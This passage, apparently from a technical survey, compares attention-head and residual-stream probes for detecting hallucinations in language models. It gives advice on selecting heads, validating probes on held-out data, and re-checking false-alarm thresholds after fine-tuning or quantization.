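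A probe may not need to read from heads at all. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether an answer will be true, compared probes on a selected head with probes on the residual stream. The results differed by at most 0.005 on two datasets, and the residual-stream probes did better on a third. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a residual-stream probe that detects statements contradicting a source text beat Lookback Lens, an attention-based detector, by 5 to 8 points on two news datasets. Lookback Lens uses where heads attend rather than what they output, so this comparison is weaker evidence about head probes.

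A stream probe avoids having to choose among a thousand heads, some of which score well by luck. A head probe may still be worthwhile if it generalizes better to data from a new source, or if the aim is to intervene on a few components. In either case, the builder should try several depths, select heads again for each separately trained model, and score the final choice on examples not used in the selection.

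The threshold should be checked separately after every update, even if AUROC is unchanged. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a set of 100 harmless prompts produces one false alarm on average, so even a doubled rate would be hard to notice. With 1,000 prompts, the expected number is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so a doubling to 20 would stand out. Duan recommends a full revalidation after any fine-tuning and a spot check after quantization.
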